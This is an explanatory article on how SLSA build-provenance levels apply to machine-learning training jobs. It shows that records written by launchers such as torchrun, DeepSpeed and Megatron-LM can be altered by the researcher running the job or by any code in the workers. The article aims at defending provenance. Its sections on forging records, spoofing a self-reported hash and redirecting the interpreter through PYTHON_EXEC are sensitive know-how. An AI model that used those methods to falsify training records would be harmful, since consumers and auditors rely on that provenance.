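# Why a Training Job Can Falsify the Provenance Its Launcher Writes

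## What do "provenance", "tenant" and "control plane" mean in SLSA?

Provenance is a record of which process made an artifact, from which inputs and on whose machines. Software engineers use the word for compiled programs and packages, and it applies in the same way to a machine-learning model, where the artifact is the file of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who downloads the weights cannot tell from them what code and data were used in training or how many steps it ran, so they have to rely on the provenance, which is only as trustworthy as whoever could have falsified it.

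Programs called launchers, such as torchrun, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM, start and coordinate the many processes in a large training job. The files they leave beside the weights record the configuration, step counts, data consumed and software versions, which is much of what a provenance record should contain. Whether those files can be trusted as provenance depends on who controls the processes that write them. The main specification on this point is Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA (pronounced "salsa"), which was developed for ordinary software. It is a project of the Open Source Security Foundation that grades how far a consumer can trust the provenance of a build.

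Two attacks show the problem that SLSA addresses. At SolarWinds, intruders got into the build platform and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour to each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file directly to the storage bucket from which users downloaded it. Reviewing the source code would have caught neither attack, because the attackers added the malicious code at a later stage.

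SLSA's website lists version 1.2 as the current version. SLSA (2025) announced it in November 2025 as backwards compatible with version 1.1. Its main addition is a Source Track, a set of rules on how people write, review and manage source code. The rules that bear on training jobs are those on build provenance, which make up the Build Track.

### Digests, provenance and attestations

Suppose a lab publishes a file called model.safetensors. Anyone can run it through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns contents of any length into a string of 64 hexadecimal characters called a digest. Changing one weight changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. The digest therefore identifies exactly one set of contents, even if the lab later uploads different contents under the same file name.

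The provenance for that file might be a short statement that the file with digest 7b1e… came out of job 4172 on the lab's cluster, which started the job from commit a93f of the lab's training repository with the configuration large.yaml. Anyone could have typed that text. It becomes an attestation when somebody signs it with a private key. A reader who holds the matching public key can then confirm that the private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the statement since. Because the statement contains the digest, the reader can also hash the file on disk to check that the statement describes that model and not another.

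The last check, which is easy to skip, is whether the provenance meets what SLSA calls "expectations". These are constraints that the package's producer sets, for example that every release must come from one named repository and one named build platform. Provenance with a genuine signature over the right digest should still fail this check if it names the wrong repository.

Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026) reports that the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main registry for Python packages, displays two kinds of attestation, or signed statement. A PyPI Publish attestation shows who uploaded a file, while a SLSA Build Provenance attestation shows the commit the file was built from, the platform that built it and the build instructions. Nicole Harris, a design contributor to PyPI, stressed that a release without any attestation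 isn't necessarily malicious, but its origin can't be verified cryptographically.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers, has signed its container images since version 1.24. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that the signature shows whether an image went through the official promotion process, but not how it was built or from which source. Signed SLSA provenance can provide that information. To check it, though, a user has to know for every project who builds the image, which identity signs, which builder the provenance claims and which repository the code comes from, and few people do this.

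### The four steps of a build

In SLSA's *Build* terminology, a build is any process that transforms input artifacts into output artifacts. It runs on a platform that many users share. The specification calls such a user a tenant, defined as "an untrusted user that builds an artifact on the platform". The control plane is the component of the platform that orchestrates each build and produces the provenance. An administrator manages it, and the model assumes that tenants cannot control it.

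1. The tenant starts the build by giving the platform external parameters, either directly or through some trigger. These are literal values, such as the address of a repository or the name of a branch. Usually at least one of them refers to an artifact that the build needs.
2. The control plane interprets the parameters, fetches an initial set of dependencies, prepares a build environment (a virtual machine or a container, say) and starts execution inside it.
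3. The tenant's steps run in that environment. They may do anything at all, including fetching more dependencies, and they end by producing one or more outputs.
4. From Build Level 2 upwards, the control plane writes provenance that describes the process.

The control plane has first-hand information about the external parameters, which it received, and the environment, which it set up. It has much less information about step 3, because it only started the tenant's code, which did the work. According to SLSA's FAQ, provenance from the control plane is coarse-grained in practice, and its list of a build's dependencies is complete only on a best-effort basis.

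The model also does not formally define "source". It splits a git repository into the reference to it, which is an external parameter, and the contents that the platform fetches, which are a dependency. This matters when the inputs are not mainly code.

### What each Build Level demands

SLSA's *Build* track basics defines levels starting at Level 0, which has no requirements. Each higher level adds requirements to the level below it.

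| Build Level | Provenance must be | Isolation | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Existent | No requirement | Mistakes |
| 2 | Authentic | Hosted platform | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | Unforgeable | Builds isolated from one another | Tampering during the build |

The middle column is based on three separate qualities of provenance. Completeness concerns what information the provenance contains, authenticity how firmly a reader can tie it to the platform, and accuracy how well its generation resists tampering from within the build. A statement can be complete and authentic but still fail on accuracy. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* lists this case among the threats to a build, where an adversary generates false provenance and gets the trusted control plane to sign it.

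At Level 1 the build must produce provenance that identifies the output by its digest and describes how the platform made it. SLSA doesn't require this provenance to be authentic, accurate or signed. Its glossary defines provenance as a kind of attestation, so an unsigned Level 1 record fits the definition loosely. The specification describes Level 1 as "trivial to bypass or forge", but the provenance helps people debug, rebuild and catch honest errors, such as a release from a commit that the main repository doesn't contain.

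Level 2 requires builds to run on a hosted platform rather than an individual's workstation. Consumers must be able to validate the authenticity of the provenance, normally through a digital signature. The central rule is that the provenance "MUST be generated by the control plane" and not by a tenant, except for a few fields, chiefly the names and digests of the outputs. The platform must have some control to stop tenants from tampering, but the specification sets no minimum strength for it, so an attack may be easy to carry out. The purpose is to make forgery a deliberate act, which deters people who could lose their jobs or face legal consequences.

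Level 3 requires provenance to strongly resist forgery by the tenant. Signing keys and other secrets "MUST NOT be accessible to the environment running the user-defined build steps", and must be stored in a secure management system that only the build service's account can access. With the same few exceptions as at Level 2, the trusted control plane must generate or verify every provenance field, so the tenant's steps cannot inject or alter the other fields. The provenance must include all external parameters, but its list of dependencies may still be incomplete.

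The isolation rules at Level 3 block indirect influence on a build, even from other builds in the same tenant's project. Builds that overlap in time must not be able to influence each other, for instance by altering each other's memory on a shared machine. Each build gets a fresh environment, so an earlier build can't leave anything behind for a later one. A build must not be able to add false entries to a cache that another build reads. If the platform opens any service that allows remote influence on a running build, the provenance must record every such interaction as an external parameter.

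Version 0.1, the initial draft of the specification, used "non-falsifiable" for the requirement now called "unforgeable". Using the older word, we call a field in a record tenant-falsifiable if the tenant could make it false without breaking into the platform, whether or not anyone has done so.

Somebody, perhaps a security engineer or an outside auditor, assesses the platform once, and ideally again at intervals, and decides up to which SLSA level to trust its signing key. Software can then check each artifact automatically, so consumers don't have to examine each build. The quality of the assessment varies a good deal. In SLSA's example of a small software team, the platform's implementer certifies its own compliance.

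The requirements also apply to any system that contributes information to the provenance. SLSA explains how this works for self-hosted runners, which are machines that a producer supplies for a hosted service to run builds on. If the platform writes the provenance and only calls the runner to do individual pieces of work, the runner faces no requirements. If the runner writes the provenance, all the requirements apply to the runner, and the platform that called it is irrelevant. If both contribute information, both must comply.

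### What SLSA leaves out

The SLSA specification does not protect against a malicious producer. Its example is SpySheriff, malware sold as anti-spyware. Such a program could have accurate provenance showing that it was built from its makers' own source code on a sound platform. For open-source software, provenance might at least lead malicious producers to put the harmful code in the public source, where somebody could find it. SLSA offers no remedy for closed-source software.

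A less obvious gap is that the Build Levels give no guarantee against a dishonest administrator. SLSA defines an administrator as a privileged user whose access may allow tampering with builds or with the control plane. It defines the platform as whatever a consumer must trust, and counts people and organisations as part of it alongside hardware and software, so administrators are among the things the consumer must trust. Level 3 claims to stop insider threats, but under these definitions that has to mean insiders who act as tenants. The 0.1 draft contained common requirements on approving, logging and auditing access to platform infrastructure, but these survive only as material for a possible future track.

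Third, Level 3 ensures only that "a well-intentioned build runs securely". The platform doesn't have to stop a producer from running a careless build, or one that calls a remote service outside the trust boundary. For example, a researcher could submit a job whose script downloads finished weights and saves them under a new name. A Level 3 platform could issue accurate provenance for that job, with the correct commit, parameters and output digest. A reader could discover that the job trains nothing by reading the script at that commit, but not from the SLSA level alone.

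An artifact's level also doesn't apply to its dependencies. A package built at Level 3 may contain libraries with no provenance, and a consumer who cares about this has to check each library separately. SLSA keeps the levels independent because, if an artifact's level could be no higher than those of its inputs, every project would have to wait for the start of its supply chain to improve first. The specification doesn't cover code quality either.

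### From software builds to training jobs

SLSA's examples of artifacts are git commits, container images and firmware, but its glossary says the specification "can be used for any artifact". SLSA's definition of a build also fits training, since a training job takes in code, data and perhaps an earlier model, and outputs weights. The correspondence below between SLSA's terms and training is an interpretation on that basis.

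| SLSA's term | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|
| Build | One training job |
| Tenant | The researcher who submits the job |
| External parameters | The values in the submission, such as a code commit, a container image's name and command-line options |
| Dependencies | Training code, libraries, datasets and any starting model |
| Build environment | All the machines and containers in which the job's steps run |
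| Outputs | The final weights and any saved checkpoints |
| Control plane | A component outside the researcher's reach that starts the job and writes the provenance |

Calling a researcher "untrusted" is a design assumption. It means the record should stay reliable even if the researcher, or somebody who has stolen the researcher's password, wants it to be false. A lab that trains on its own cluster is both the producer and the platform operator, and the researcher is its employee. SLSA can help that lab detect a rogue researcher, but it gives far less to an outsider who distrusts the lab as a whole, because the lab's administrators control the signing component.

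The distinction between parameters and steps matters more in training than in compiling, because much of what people want to know about a model is determined while the job runs. The learning rate, for example, sets how far each training step moves the weights. If the researcher passes it as an option in the submission, it is an external parameter, and the control plane can attest that the researcher requested that value, though not that the script used it. If it is in a configuration file that the platform fetches at the start, the file is a dependency, and the control plane can record the file's digest. If the training script computes the value as it runs, or overrides the one in the file, the actual value exists only inside the third step of the build, and any record of it comes from code that the researcher controls.

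## On which side of the boundary do training launchers run?

Launchers normally run on the tenant's side. The cluster starts them under the researcher's account, usually in the same container as the training script, so the script can change anything they write. torchrun, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM start their processes in different ways, and the differences affect which facts about a job the platform can observe directly.

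### From submission to the first training step

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on four nodes with eight GPUs each. A node is a machine, or a container that takes the place of one. Many research clusters use a scheduler called Slurm, which has two parts that the researcher can't change. Its controller runs on a machine that administrators manage, and a daemon (a permanent background process) runs with administrator rights on every node.

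The researcher submits a batch script. The controller queues the job, later allocates four nodes to it, and has the daemon on the first node start the script under the researcher's account. The script asks Slurm to start one copy of torchrun on each node, normally inside a container that holds the training software. Every later process in the job descends from those four copies.

torchrun is the launcher that comes with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its four copies have no connection to each other at first. They make contact through a rendezvous, a shared store where each node registers. PyTorch's *torchrun (Elastic Launch)* (2026) lists three settings for it: an identifier for the job, which the user defines, the kind of store, and the store's network address. The job then goes through these steps:

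1. Each copy of torchrun runs an agent, a process that manages the workers on its own node. The four agents connect to the store under the same job identifier. With c10d, the kind of store that PyTorch recommends, the store runs on one of the job's own nodes, and the user chooses which.
2. Once the agents have all joined, they settle the numbering of the workers. Four nodes with eight workers each give a "world size" of 32 and ranks from 0 to 31.
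3. Each agent starts its eight workers. In an early version of the launcher's source code from PyTorch, the command for each worker is the local Python interpreter followed by the path of the user's script and its arguments. The agent passes the rank, the world size and the address of the machine with rank 0 to each worker as environment variables, which are named values that a process inherits from the one that started it.
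4. The script in each worker uses those variables to connect to the other 31 workers, loads a checkpoint if there is one, and begins training.

The agents stay alive to watch the workers. If one worker fails, they stop all 32 and start them again, up to a limit the user sets. A worker may have a different rank after the restart. According to PyTorch's source code, the standard agent manages only the workers on its own host and does not communicate with agents on other hosts. It gets its information about the rest of the job from the store.

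| Process | Account | Where it runs | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slurm controller | Service account | Administrators' machine | Job queue and allocations |
| Slurm daemon | Administrator (root) | Each node, outside the container | Everything on the node |
| Batch script | Researcher | First node | Researcher's files and credentials |
| torchrun agent, with the c10d store on one node | Researcher | Container on each node | Researcher's files and credentials that the container exposes |
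| Worker | Researcher | Same container as its agent | The same files and credentials, and a GPU |

The credentials in the last three rows often include tokens for an experiment tracker or a model registry. Kubernetes, which can replace Slurm here, also puts a token for its own API into each container by default. Processes in these containers often run as the container's root user, which gives a training script even more control over its environment.

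The agent and its workers share an account and a named pipe, a special file for passing messages. PyTorch's documentation describes an environment variable that gives workers the pipe's location. A worker can also look up its agent's process number and stop the agent, or rewrite a file that the agent has just written. This requires no software flaw, because the operating system treats both processes as the same user.

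Values can also cross from the platform's side to the tenant's while the job is starting. NVIDIA's *Environment Variables Reference* for DGX Cloud Lepton, a managed platform, describes variables that the platform sets for each job, such as the number of machines and the type and number of accelerators. In NVIDIA's example, a short script works out the remaining settings from these and calls torchrun's main module. The platform's machine count comes directly from its own allocation, but the script could pass torchrun a different number, and torchrun would start with that one.

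NVIDIA's example script sets the variable WORLD_SIZE to the number of machines, which would be 4 in the job above, but torchrun sets it to 32 for each worker. An honest record of WORLD_SIZE could therefore contain either value, depending on which process read it.

### DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM

DeepSpeed, Microsoft's library for training large models, has its own launcher, which can start jobs over SSH, the standard protocol for remote login. The researcher runs the launcher on one machine. It reads a host file that lists each machine and how many GPUs to use there, then opens a remote shell on each one, by default with pdsh, a tool that runs one command on many machines at once. Each shell starts a second DeepSpeed program, which starts one worker per GPU and gives each worker a rank and a world size, much as torchrun does. DeepSpeed also copies some of the researcher's environment variables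 to the other machines, along with any listed in a file called .deepspeed_env.

The researcher, or a script that the researcher submitted, usually writes the host file, so the file is not evidence of what the scheduler allocated. The SSH server on each machine may well belong to the platform, but it starts a shell under the researcher's account after checking that whoever is logging in holds the researcher's key. The resulting processes therefore still belong to the tenant.

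A launcher that uses remote shells also needs a private key to log in without a password, and any worker running under the same account on that machine can read the key. A training script could use it to start more processes on the other machines partway through the run, and the provenance the launcher wrote at the start would not include them. Slurm's accounting can also miss these processes unless administrators have configured it to track those started over SSH.

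NVIDIA's Megatron-LM is a launcher only in a loose sense, because it consists mainly of training code. Its examples use torchrun to start scripts such as pretrain_gpt.py, which each worker runs. Each worker reads its rank and the world size from the environment, and Megatron-LM then assigns the workers to groups that divide up the model and the data. If it splits each layer across eight GPUs and the stack of layers into two stages, one copy of the model takes 16 GPUs, so 32 workers train two copies in parallel.

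Some clusters have Slurm start all 32 workers directly, without torchrun. This removes the agent and gives the platform first-hand information about how many workers it started and with what command. The platform gains no information about what the workers do next, because the code that reads Megatron-LM's configuration and saves its checkpoints runs inside the workers, under the researcher's account, with or without torchrun.

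### SLSA's rule for distributed builds

SLSA defines the environment of a distributed build as "the collection of all such machines/containers/VMs that run steps". Training steps run on all four nodes of the example job, so all 32 workers belong to a single build environment, along with the four agents and the c10d store, which run in the same containers. This holds even though the rank 0 worker often writes files for the others and the store coordinates the whole job.

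Under SLSA's guidance for assessing platforms, tenants "are free to modify the build environment arbitrarily", and that environment must be isolated from the control plane. torchrun, as people ordinarily use it, cannot meet this requirement because it runs inside the build environment.

PyTorch and SLSA use "control plane" differently. PyTorch's documentation describes the elastic agent, the process that torchrun runs on each node, as "the control plane of torchelastic". (torchelastic is the part of PyTorch that restarts workers and handles changes in the number of nodes.) The phrase means that the agent directs the workers. SLSA also requires the control plane to be outside the tenant's control, and a process can direct other processes without meeting that condition.

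The guidance also defines the attacker's goal formally. If a build with external parameters P produces an artifact with digest X, and a build with parameters P′ produces one with digest Y, the attacker wants provenance that attributes Y to P. In training, P might specify a reviewed commit and an approved list of datasets, while P′ specifies the same commit and one extra dataset. If the launcher writes the provenance, the researcher can run the job with P′, then replace P′ with P in the file before anyone collects it. If the control plane writes the provenance, it records P′, and a consumer who expects P rejects the weights.

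### What separates one process from another

Because of how PyTorch's networking works, a platform can't keep part of the job trustworthy by, for example, reserving one node for a record-keeping process that joins the other workers and observes them. PyTorch's *Security Policy*, in the copy distributed with version 2.6, explains that its distributed features are for internal communication only. For performance reasons, they have no authorization protocol and send messages unencrypted. They accept connections from anywhere and execute the work they receive without checking it. Anybody with access to the network can therefore run arbitrary code "with the privileges of the user running PyTorch".

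A record-keeper that joined the job through these features would expose its own account to every worker. The PyTorch project chose this design knowingly and states that the behaviour is not a vulnerability. Debian, a Linux distribution that packages PyTorch, likewise classes *CVE-2024-48063*, a reported remote code execution flaw in one of these features, as a non-issue because PyTorch documents the feature for internal use only.

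The lack of authentication also matters between jobs. PyTorch advises giving jobs on the same host different ports, since sharing a port could cause a conflict or, worse, merge the jobs into one. That would be an accident, but SLSA Level 3 requires that overlapping builds cannot influence each other even when someone tries. SLSA's assessment questions include whether build environments can open services on the network and, if so, how the platform prevents interference through them. The platform has to provide this protection itself, for instance with network rules that let only a job's own nodes reach one another.

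torchrun can also run elastically, with a minimum and a maximum number of nodes. When a new node arrives, the agents stop all the workers, form a new group that includes it, and start again. Nothing in PyTorch checks that the scheduler allocated the new node. If the network allows the connection, a researcher could bring in a machine from outside the allocation, and the scheduler's list of nodes would then be accurate about what it allocated but incomplete about where the training ran.

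### "The platform supplied the container"

On some managed platforms, the operator builds the container image and sets torchrun as its entry point, the command that runs when the container starts. The researcher supplies only a script and some options. So torchrun seems to belong to the operator, who can attest to having started a given image with a given command.

That statement is good provenance, but it comes from the control plane and covers only the start of the job. Anything torchrun writes afterwards comes from inside the build environment, where the researcher's script also runs. The operator's choice of image doesn't affect who can change those files later.

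Options can defeat the arrangement even earlier. If the environment variable PYTHON_EXEC is set, torchrun runs the researcher's script with the program it names instead of the usual Python interpreter. A researcher who can set environment variables on the platform can point PYTHON_EXEC at any program in reachable storage. The genuine torchrun, in the operator's image, will then start that program 32 times as if it were Python. A Level 3 platform would have to list the variable as an external parameter, so that a reader of the provenance could at least see it.

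SLSA's *Build Environment track*, a working draft for a possible addition to the specification, uses the term "build agent" for a program like this, which the platform provides and which executes the tenant's build from inside the build environment. From the track's second level upwards, the platform has to compare signed measurements of the agent and the rest of the image with known good values before it hands over the tenant's job, so being provided by the platform isn't enough to make the agent trustworthy.

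### "The launcher is unmodified open source"

Provenance from torchrun is reliable only if the tenant could not have changed the running copy, its inputs or its output. Anyone can read torchrun's source code, and thousands of people use it, so somebody would probably notice if the published code falsified records, but they would not necessarily notice a change to one running copy.

Tekton, an open-source system for running builds on Kubernetes, illustrates this distinction. According to SLSA, a particular installation of Tekton could be a build platform, "while Tekton itself is not". Unlike a code repository, an installation has administrators, machines and access rules that somebody can assess.

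Even if the researcher doesn't modify torchrun, it can attest to very little. It receives the path of a script, the script's arguments, the number of workers, and a job identifier that the user chose, and later it detects failures and counts restarts. It doesn't check that the script matches any commit. The learning rate and the data usually pass through it only as text on the command line, if at all. An unmodified launcher can therefore accurately record inputs that are false or incomplete.

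Open source helps once a launcher runs in the control plane. One of SLSA's assessment questions is how the operator gains confidence in the control plane's software, and its examples of good answers include building from source, which is easier when the code is open.

### "The launcher can report its own hash"

This objection is an attempt to repair the previous one. The launcher computes the SHA-256 digest of its own program file and includes it in the record. A reader compares it with the digest of the official release, and a match is supposed to show that the official launcher wrote the record.

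The check fails because the digest of the official release is public. A researcher who has altered the launcher can make it print that digest instead of computing its own, and the record will look the same as one from the official release. To identify a file by its digest, a reader needs to have the file and compute the digest independently, but here the reader has only the 64 characters that the launcher supplied.

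Sending a new random number with each check doesn't stop the altered launcher from passing. A verifier could ask for the digest of that number followed by the launcher's file, so that nobody could prepare the answer in advance. The altered launcher would keep a copy of the official file and compute the digest from that.

The self-reported hash can also be correct and still mislead. torchrun is a Python program that loads many other files as it starts, and the researcher can change a setting that determines where Python looks for them. The main file's hash then matches the official one, but Python runs a different version of some other module. Even if every part of the launcher is genuine, a worker can edit the record after the launcher writes it.

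A second program could measure the launcher, but if it runs in the same container, the researcher can alter that program too. The chain of measurements has to end at something the tenant can't alter. In the Build Environment draft, the agent may request and pass on a measurement, but the layer beneath the agent signs it. That layer is the host system at the second level and hardware at the third. Even then, the draft assumes that software the job installs while running can be trusted. It mentions runtime checks only as a possible fourth level, and its section on distributed builds still contains only the word "TODO".

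### When a launcher would count as control plane

SLSA's requirements don't exclude launchers by name. A launcher like torchrun could be part of the control plane if an operator ran it as a protected service. Administrators would have to start and configure it under an account that the job's processes cannot use. It would also have to run outside the job's containers, behind isolation that a malicious script could not easily break, and meet the Level 3 rules on signing keys, provenance fields and external parameters.

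The launcher and the workers could in principle share a node, because SLSA's examples of isolation include virtual machines, containers and sandboxed processes. Running them under different accounts would be a start, but an assessor would have to judge whether that barrier was strong enough. Workers running as root in the launcher's container would remove the barrier.

Ordinary software builds already have this kind of separation. According to the slides of a conference talk, *From 0 to SLSA Level 3*, GitLab's backend writes the provenance after a build job ends, using the source, the commit and details of the machine that ran the job. It then signs the provenance with an identity token that the job never has access to. SLSA's sample verifier configuration takes a similar approach on GitHub. It gives Level 3 trust to one specific workflow, a published sequence of automated steps for generating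 provenance, and identifies that workflow by its location and version.

A researcher who rents four GPU servers from a cloud provider, logs in as root and starts torchrun by hand becomes the operator and controls everything from the operating system upwards. The provider can attest that it started four servers from a certain disk image, but no component in this set-up can attest the training job unless the provider or someone else runs one that the researcher can't log in to.

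An operator can also avoid the question by not relying on the launcher for provenance. As with a self-hosted runner that only does pieces of work, the platform could start the job and write the record, while torchrun stays in the researcher's container as one more dependency. Wherever the launcher runs, the platform can attest the image, the command, the nodes it allocated and the digests of the files it collected at the end. A launcher outside the container has no more access than Slurm does to a learning rate that a worker computes during the run.

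## What do these tools record, and how can the record differ from the run?

torchrun, DeepSpeed and Megatron-LM between them write down most of what a reader would want to know about a training run, but very little of it comes from a measurement. Most of the saved values are either settings that the researcher typed or running totals that a worker kept in memory. The platform has its own copy of only a few of them, such as the command line and the number of nodes.

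### torchrun's identifiers and counts

torchrun leaves almost no permanent record. Among the environment variables that it sets for the workers, PyTorch lists the number of restarts so far, the maximum number allowed and a run identifier, which is the rendezvous identifier that the user chose. In PyTorch's example commands it is a job number, which is sensible, but torchrun accepts other text too. Two unrelated runs can therefore share an identifier, and one long run can have several if the researcher resubmits it.

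Torchrun assigns the ranks and the world size automatically, which its source file, Facebook's *run.py*, lists as an improvement over an older launcher. Ranks can change at a restart, so two log lines about rank 5 may refer to different GPUs. An elastic job can also change its world size, and a checkpoint with one field for it holds only the value at the time of saving.

The restart count is closer to a measurement, because the agent counts restarts that it carried out. But it covers only one launch, so it starts again at zero if the scheduler stops the job and the researcher resubmits it. It also doesn't record how much work each restart lost. The script resumes from its last checkpoint, so if a worker fails at step 10,400 and the last checkpoint is from step 10,000, the GPUs repeat 400 steps. If the run ends at step 20,000, the weights have had 20,000 steps of training, but the GPUs computed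 20,400.

After a failure, torchrun prints a summary with the time, rank, host and process number of each error. On each node it labels the earliest error as the "Root Cause", which PyTorch describes as a heuristic. The summary includes the chain of function calls that led to the error only if the researcher has marked the script's main function for this purpose. Otherwise it describes the error only by its exit code. torchrun can also save each worker's printed output, but the script determines what that output contains.

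None of this covers the training itself. In the structure PyTorch recommends, the user's script loads a checkpoint, runs the steps and decides when to save, so a record of steps or data has to come from the script or a library it calls.

### DeepSpeed's configuration and checkpoints

DeepSpeed takes its settings from a file or from a Python dictionary. In the example in DeepSpeed's *Model Checkpointing*, the script passes the dictionary to DeepSpeed when it starts the engine, the object that runs the training steps. DeepSpeed therefore uses any changes the script has already made to the dictionary, while a configuration file on disk may be an earlier version.

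The configuration file may not contain the value. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and publishes training software, gives an example DeepSpeed configuration that sets the batch size to "auto". The number comes from the launch command, which sets 24 sequences per device, so someone who archives only the configuration file will have no record of the batch size.

To save a checkpoint, the script calls a DeepSpeed function with a directory, an optional tag and an optional dictionary called client_state. The tag names the checkpoint's folder, and if the script doesn't supply one, DeepSpeed uses its own step count, as in global_step14. By default, DeepSpeed also updates a file called "latest", which it later uses to find the newest checkpoint. The script fills client_state with anything it will need when it resumes, often the number of samples consumed or the position in the data. DeepSpeed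 stores the dictionary and returns it on loading, but has no independent information to check its contents against.

Much of this information is lost before publication. During training, DeepSpeed may split the weights and the optimizer's state across many files, and it provides a script that merges them into one weights file for sharing. The merged file leaves out the step counter and client_state. If the lab wants to publish those too, somebody has to put them beside the weights, and readers must trust that person to have matched the record to the right file. A digest in a signed statement would establish which file the record belongs to, but the counter could still be wrong.

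### Megatron-LM's arguments and counters

Megatron-LM saves more in its checkpoints, which contain the run's arguments, the iteration number, the states of the optimizer, learning-rate schedule, and random number generators, and a running total of floating-point operations (the individual additions and multiplications of training). People often use this total to express how large a run was. A text file beside the checkpoints, latest_checkpointed_iteration.txt, holds the iteration number of the newest one.

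The saved arguments are a Python object that the program keeps changing as it runs, so they may not match the command line. Megatron-LM stores the number of training samples consumed in this object. The saved version therefore mixes values the researcher set with values the program calculated later, without marking which are which.

Megatron Bridge, a newer NVIDIA library built on the same core, separates training state from configuration better. According to NVIDIA, its checkpoints store the iteration count, the consumed samples and the schedule's state as training state, and the complete configuration in a file called run_config.yaml. They also store the state of the data loader, which feeds sequences to the workers, so that a resumed run continues from the same place in the data. When NVIDIA's code reads a Megatron-LM checkpoint folder, it takes the iteration number from the text file.

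The training code calculates the operation count instead of reading it from the GPU. The functions in NVIDIA's *bridge.training.utils.flop_utils* use the model's design and the sequence lengths to work out how many operations a batch should take, so the total omits any work the formula doesn't cover. NVIDIA's reference shows that the function that saves a checkpoint receives the total as an integer from whatever code calls it.

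Developers also differ on what to count. TevenLeScao proposed a change to the version of Megatron kept by BigScience, the research collaboration that trained the BLOOM model. It counts operations in billions to avoid overflow, and it leaves out operations on embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into vectors. Two tools could therefore give different totals for the same run and both be correct.

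Megatron-LM checks some saved arguments when it loads a checkpoint. In an older copy of *megatron/checkpointing.py*, the program stops if the saved number of layers, layer width or number of attention heads differs from the new run's settings. It also compares several vocabulary settings. These checks protect against loading weights into a model of the wrong shape. They don't cover the learning rate or the data, which a researcher may legitimately change between training stages.

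### The Hugging Face Trainer and experiment trackers

Many smaller projects use Hugging Face's Trainer, a ready-made training loop that can run under torchrun and use DeepSpeed. It writes a text file, trainer_state.json, with the step, the epoch (the number of passes through the data), the batch size, token and operation counts, and a history of the loss, which measures the model's prediction error.

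One published *trainer state* file comes from a run of 40,686 steps and three epochs. At step 500 it records a loss of 0.7878 and a learning rate of about 4.9387 × 10⁻⁵. The learning rates at steps 500 and 1,000 both match, to within one step, a straight-line fall from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to zero over the whole run, and the epoch values are exactly proportional to the step. Checking for such agreement can reveal a careless edit, but the agreement is weak evidence that the run took place, because anyone can calculate these numbers without training anything. Nobody can calculate the loss in advance, but nothing in the file distinguishes a loss the worker measured from one somebody typed.

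Published files also contain values that can't describe a real run. A second *trainer state* file records about 8.7 × 10¹⁴ operations over ten steps but zero input tokens. The Trainer counts tokens only if the user turns that option on, so it was probably off. A third file has a step count of zero and the words "NEED CHANGE" where the batch size belongs. It looks like a template that somebody meant to fill in by hand.

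The Trainer's operation count has the same weakness as Megatron-LM's. According to the documentation for Kaira, a library that builds on the Trainer, the Trainer gets this count for most models by calling a function in the model's own code. Counters in other trainers work similarly. In *Source code for olmo_core.train.trainer*, from the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-core, the numbers of tokens seen and petaflops (here, quadrillions of operations) are ordinary variables that start at zero.

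Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases collect and graph metrics from a run. The metrics come from inside the job, though the records look more independent because they are stored on another company's servers. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a callback, code that the Trainer runs at set moments, which sends the metrics to Weights & Biases. Users can replace its setup method with their own. A tracker's operator may know when a number arrived, but not whether the worker calculated it.

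Callbacks can modify the run, although Hugging Face's Japanese page on callbacks, *コールバック数*, describes them as "read-only" apart from a control object through which they can, for example, stop training early. The page tells users who want to change the training loop to write their own version of the Trainer. This is a rule of good design, but a callback receives the run's arguments, its state and the model itself, and Python doesn't prevent it from modifying them.

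### Where each value comes from

| Value | Origin | Who can change it | What the platform has independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| torchrun's run identifier | User's option | Researcher | Command line |
| Ranks and world size | torchrun's agents | Researcher, any worker | Nodes it allocated |
| Restart count | torchrun's agents | Researcher, any worker | Restarts of the whole job |
| Logs and error summaries | Agents and script | Researcher, any worker | Output it captured itself |
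| DeepSpeed configuration | File, then script | Researcher, any worker | Digest of a file it fetched |
| DeepSpeed's checkpoint tag | Step counter or script | Any worker | Folder name, if it collects the folder |
| DeepSpeed's client_state | Script | Any worker | Nothing |
| Megatron-LM's arguments | Command line, then training code | Researcher, any worker | Original command line |
| Iteration and samples consumed | Counters in memory | Any worker | Nothing |
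| Operation total | Formula in training code | Any worker | Nothing |
| Trainer's loss history | Worker | Any worker, anyone who can edit the file | Nothing |
| Tracker entries | Callback in a worker | Researcher, any worker | Nothing |

A worker runs the researcher's script together with PyTorch, data-handling packages and perhaps dozens of other libraries, and all that code has the same access to the counters. A tenant-falsifiable record can therefore be falsified by someone the researcher has never met, such as the author of a malicious package.

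The platform can limit some of this, without having to interpret the values, by copying each checkpoint into storage that the job can't write to. The job can't alter that copy later, but the copy will still contain any false values that were in the original checkpoint.

### SLSA's formal attacker

The attacker in SLSA's model wants provenance that lists parameters P for an artifact that came from P′. SLSA describes two ways to get it. The attacker can run an illegitimate build and tamper with its provenance until it matches what consumers expect, as the researcher in the earlier example does by replacing P′ with P in the file. Or the attacker can tamper with a legitimate build, whose provenance already matches. In training, that would mean submitting the approved job and then changing what the workers do. If the job writes its own provenance, the same access is enough for both attacks.

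SLSA also defines three kinds of adversary for assessing a build platform. A project contributor can run arbitrary code, but only in their own builds. A project maintainer can also start builds under the project's identity and change the configuration of the build under attack. An administrator can access the control plane's secrets. A researcher who trains a lab's model usually has a maintainer's access. The Level 3 rule that keeps one build from influencing another gives little protection against this researcher, who already controls the build that produces the model.

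A verifier can catch a changed parameter by requiring all the external parameters to match their expected values. In an example from SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, consumers expect a package to be built from a workflow called release.yml, but an adversary builds it from debug.yml, so the verifier can reject it. SLSA also advises verifiers to reject any parameter they don't recognise, though they may accept a range of values if every value in it is safe. For example, a lab could accept any learning rate between two limits but only one list of datasets.

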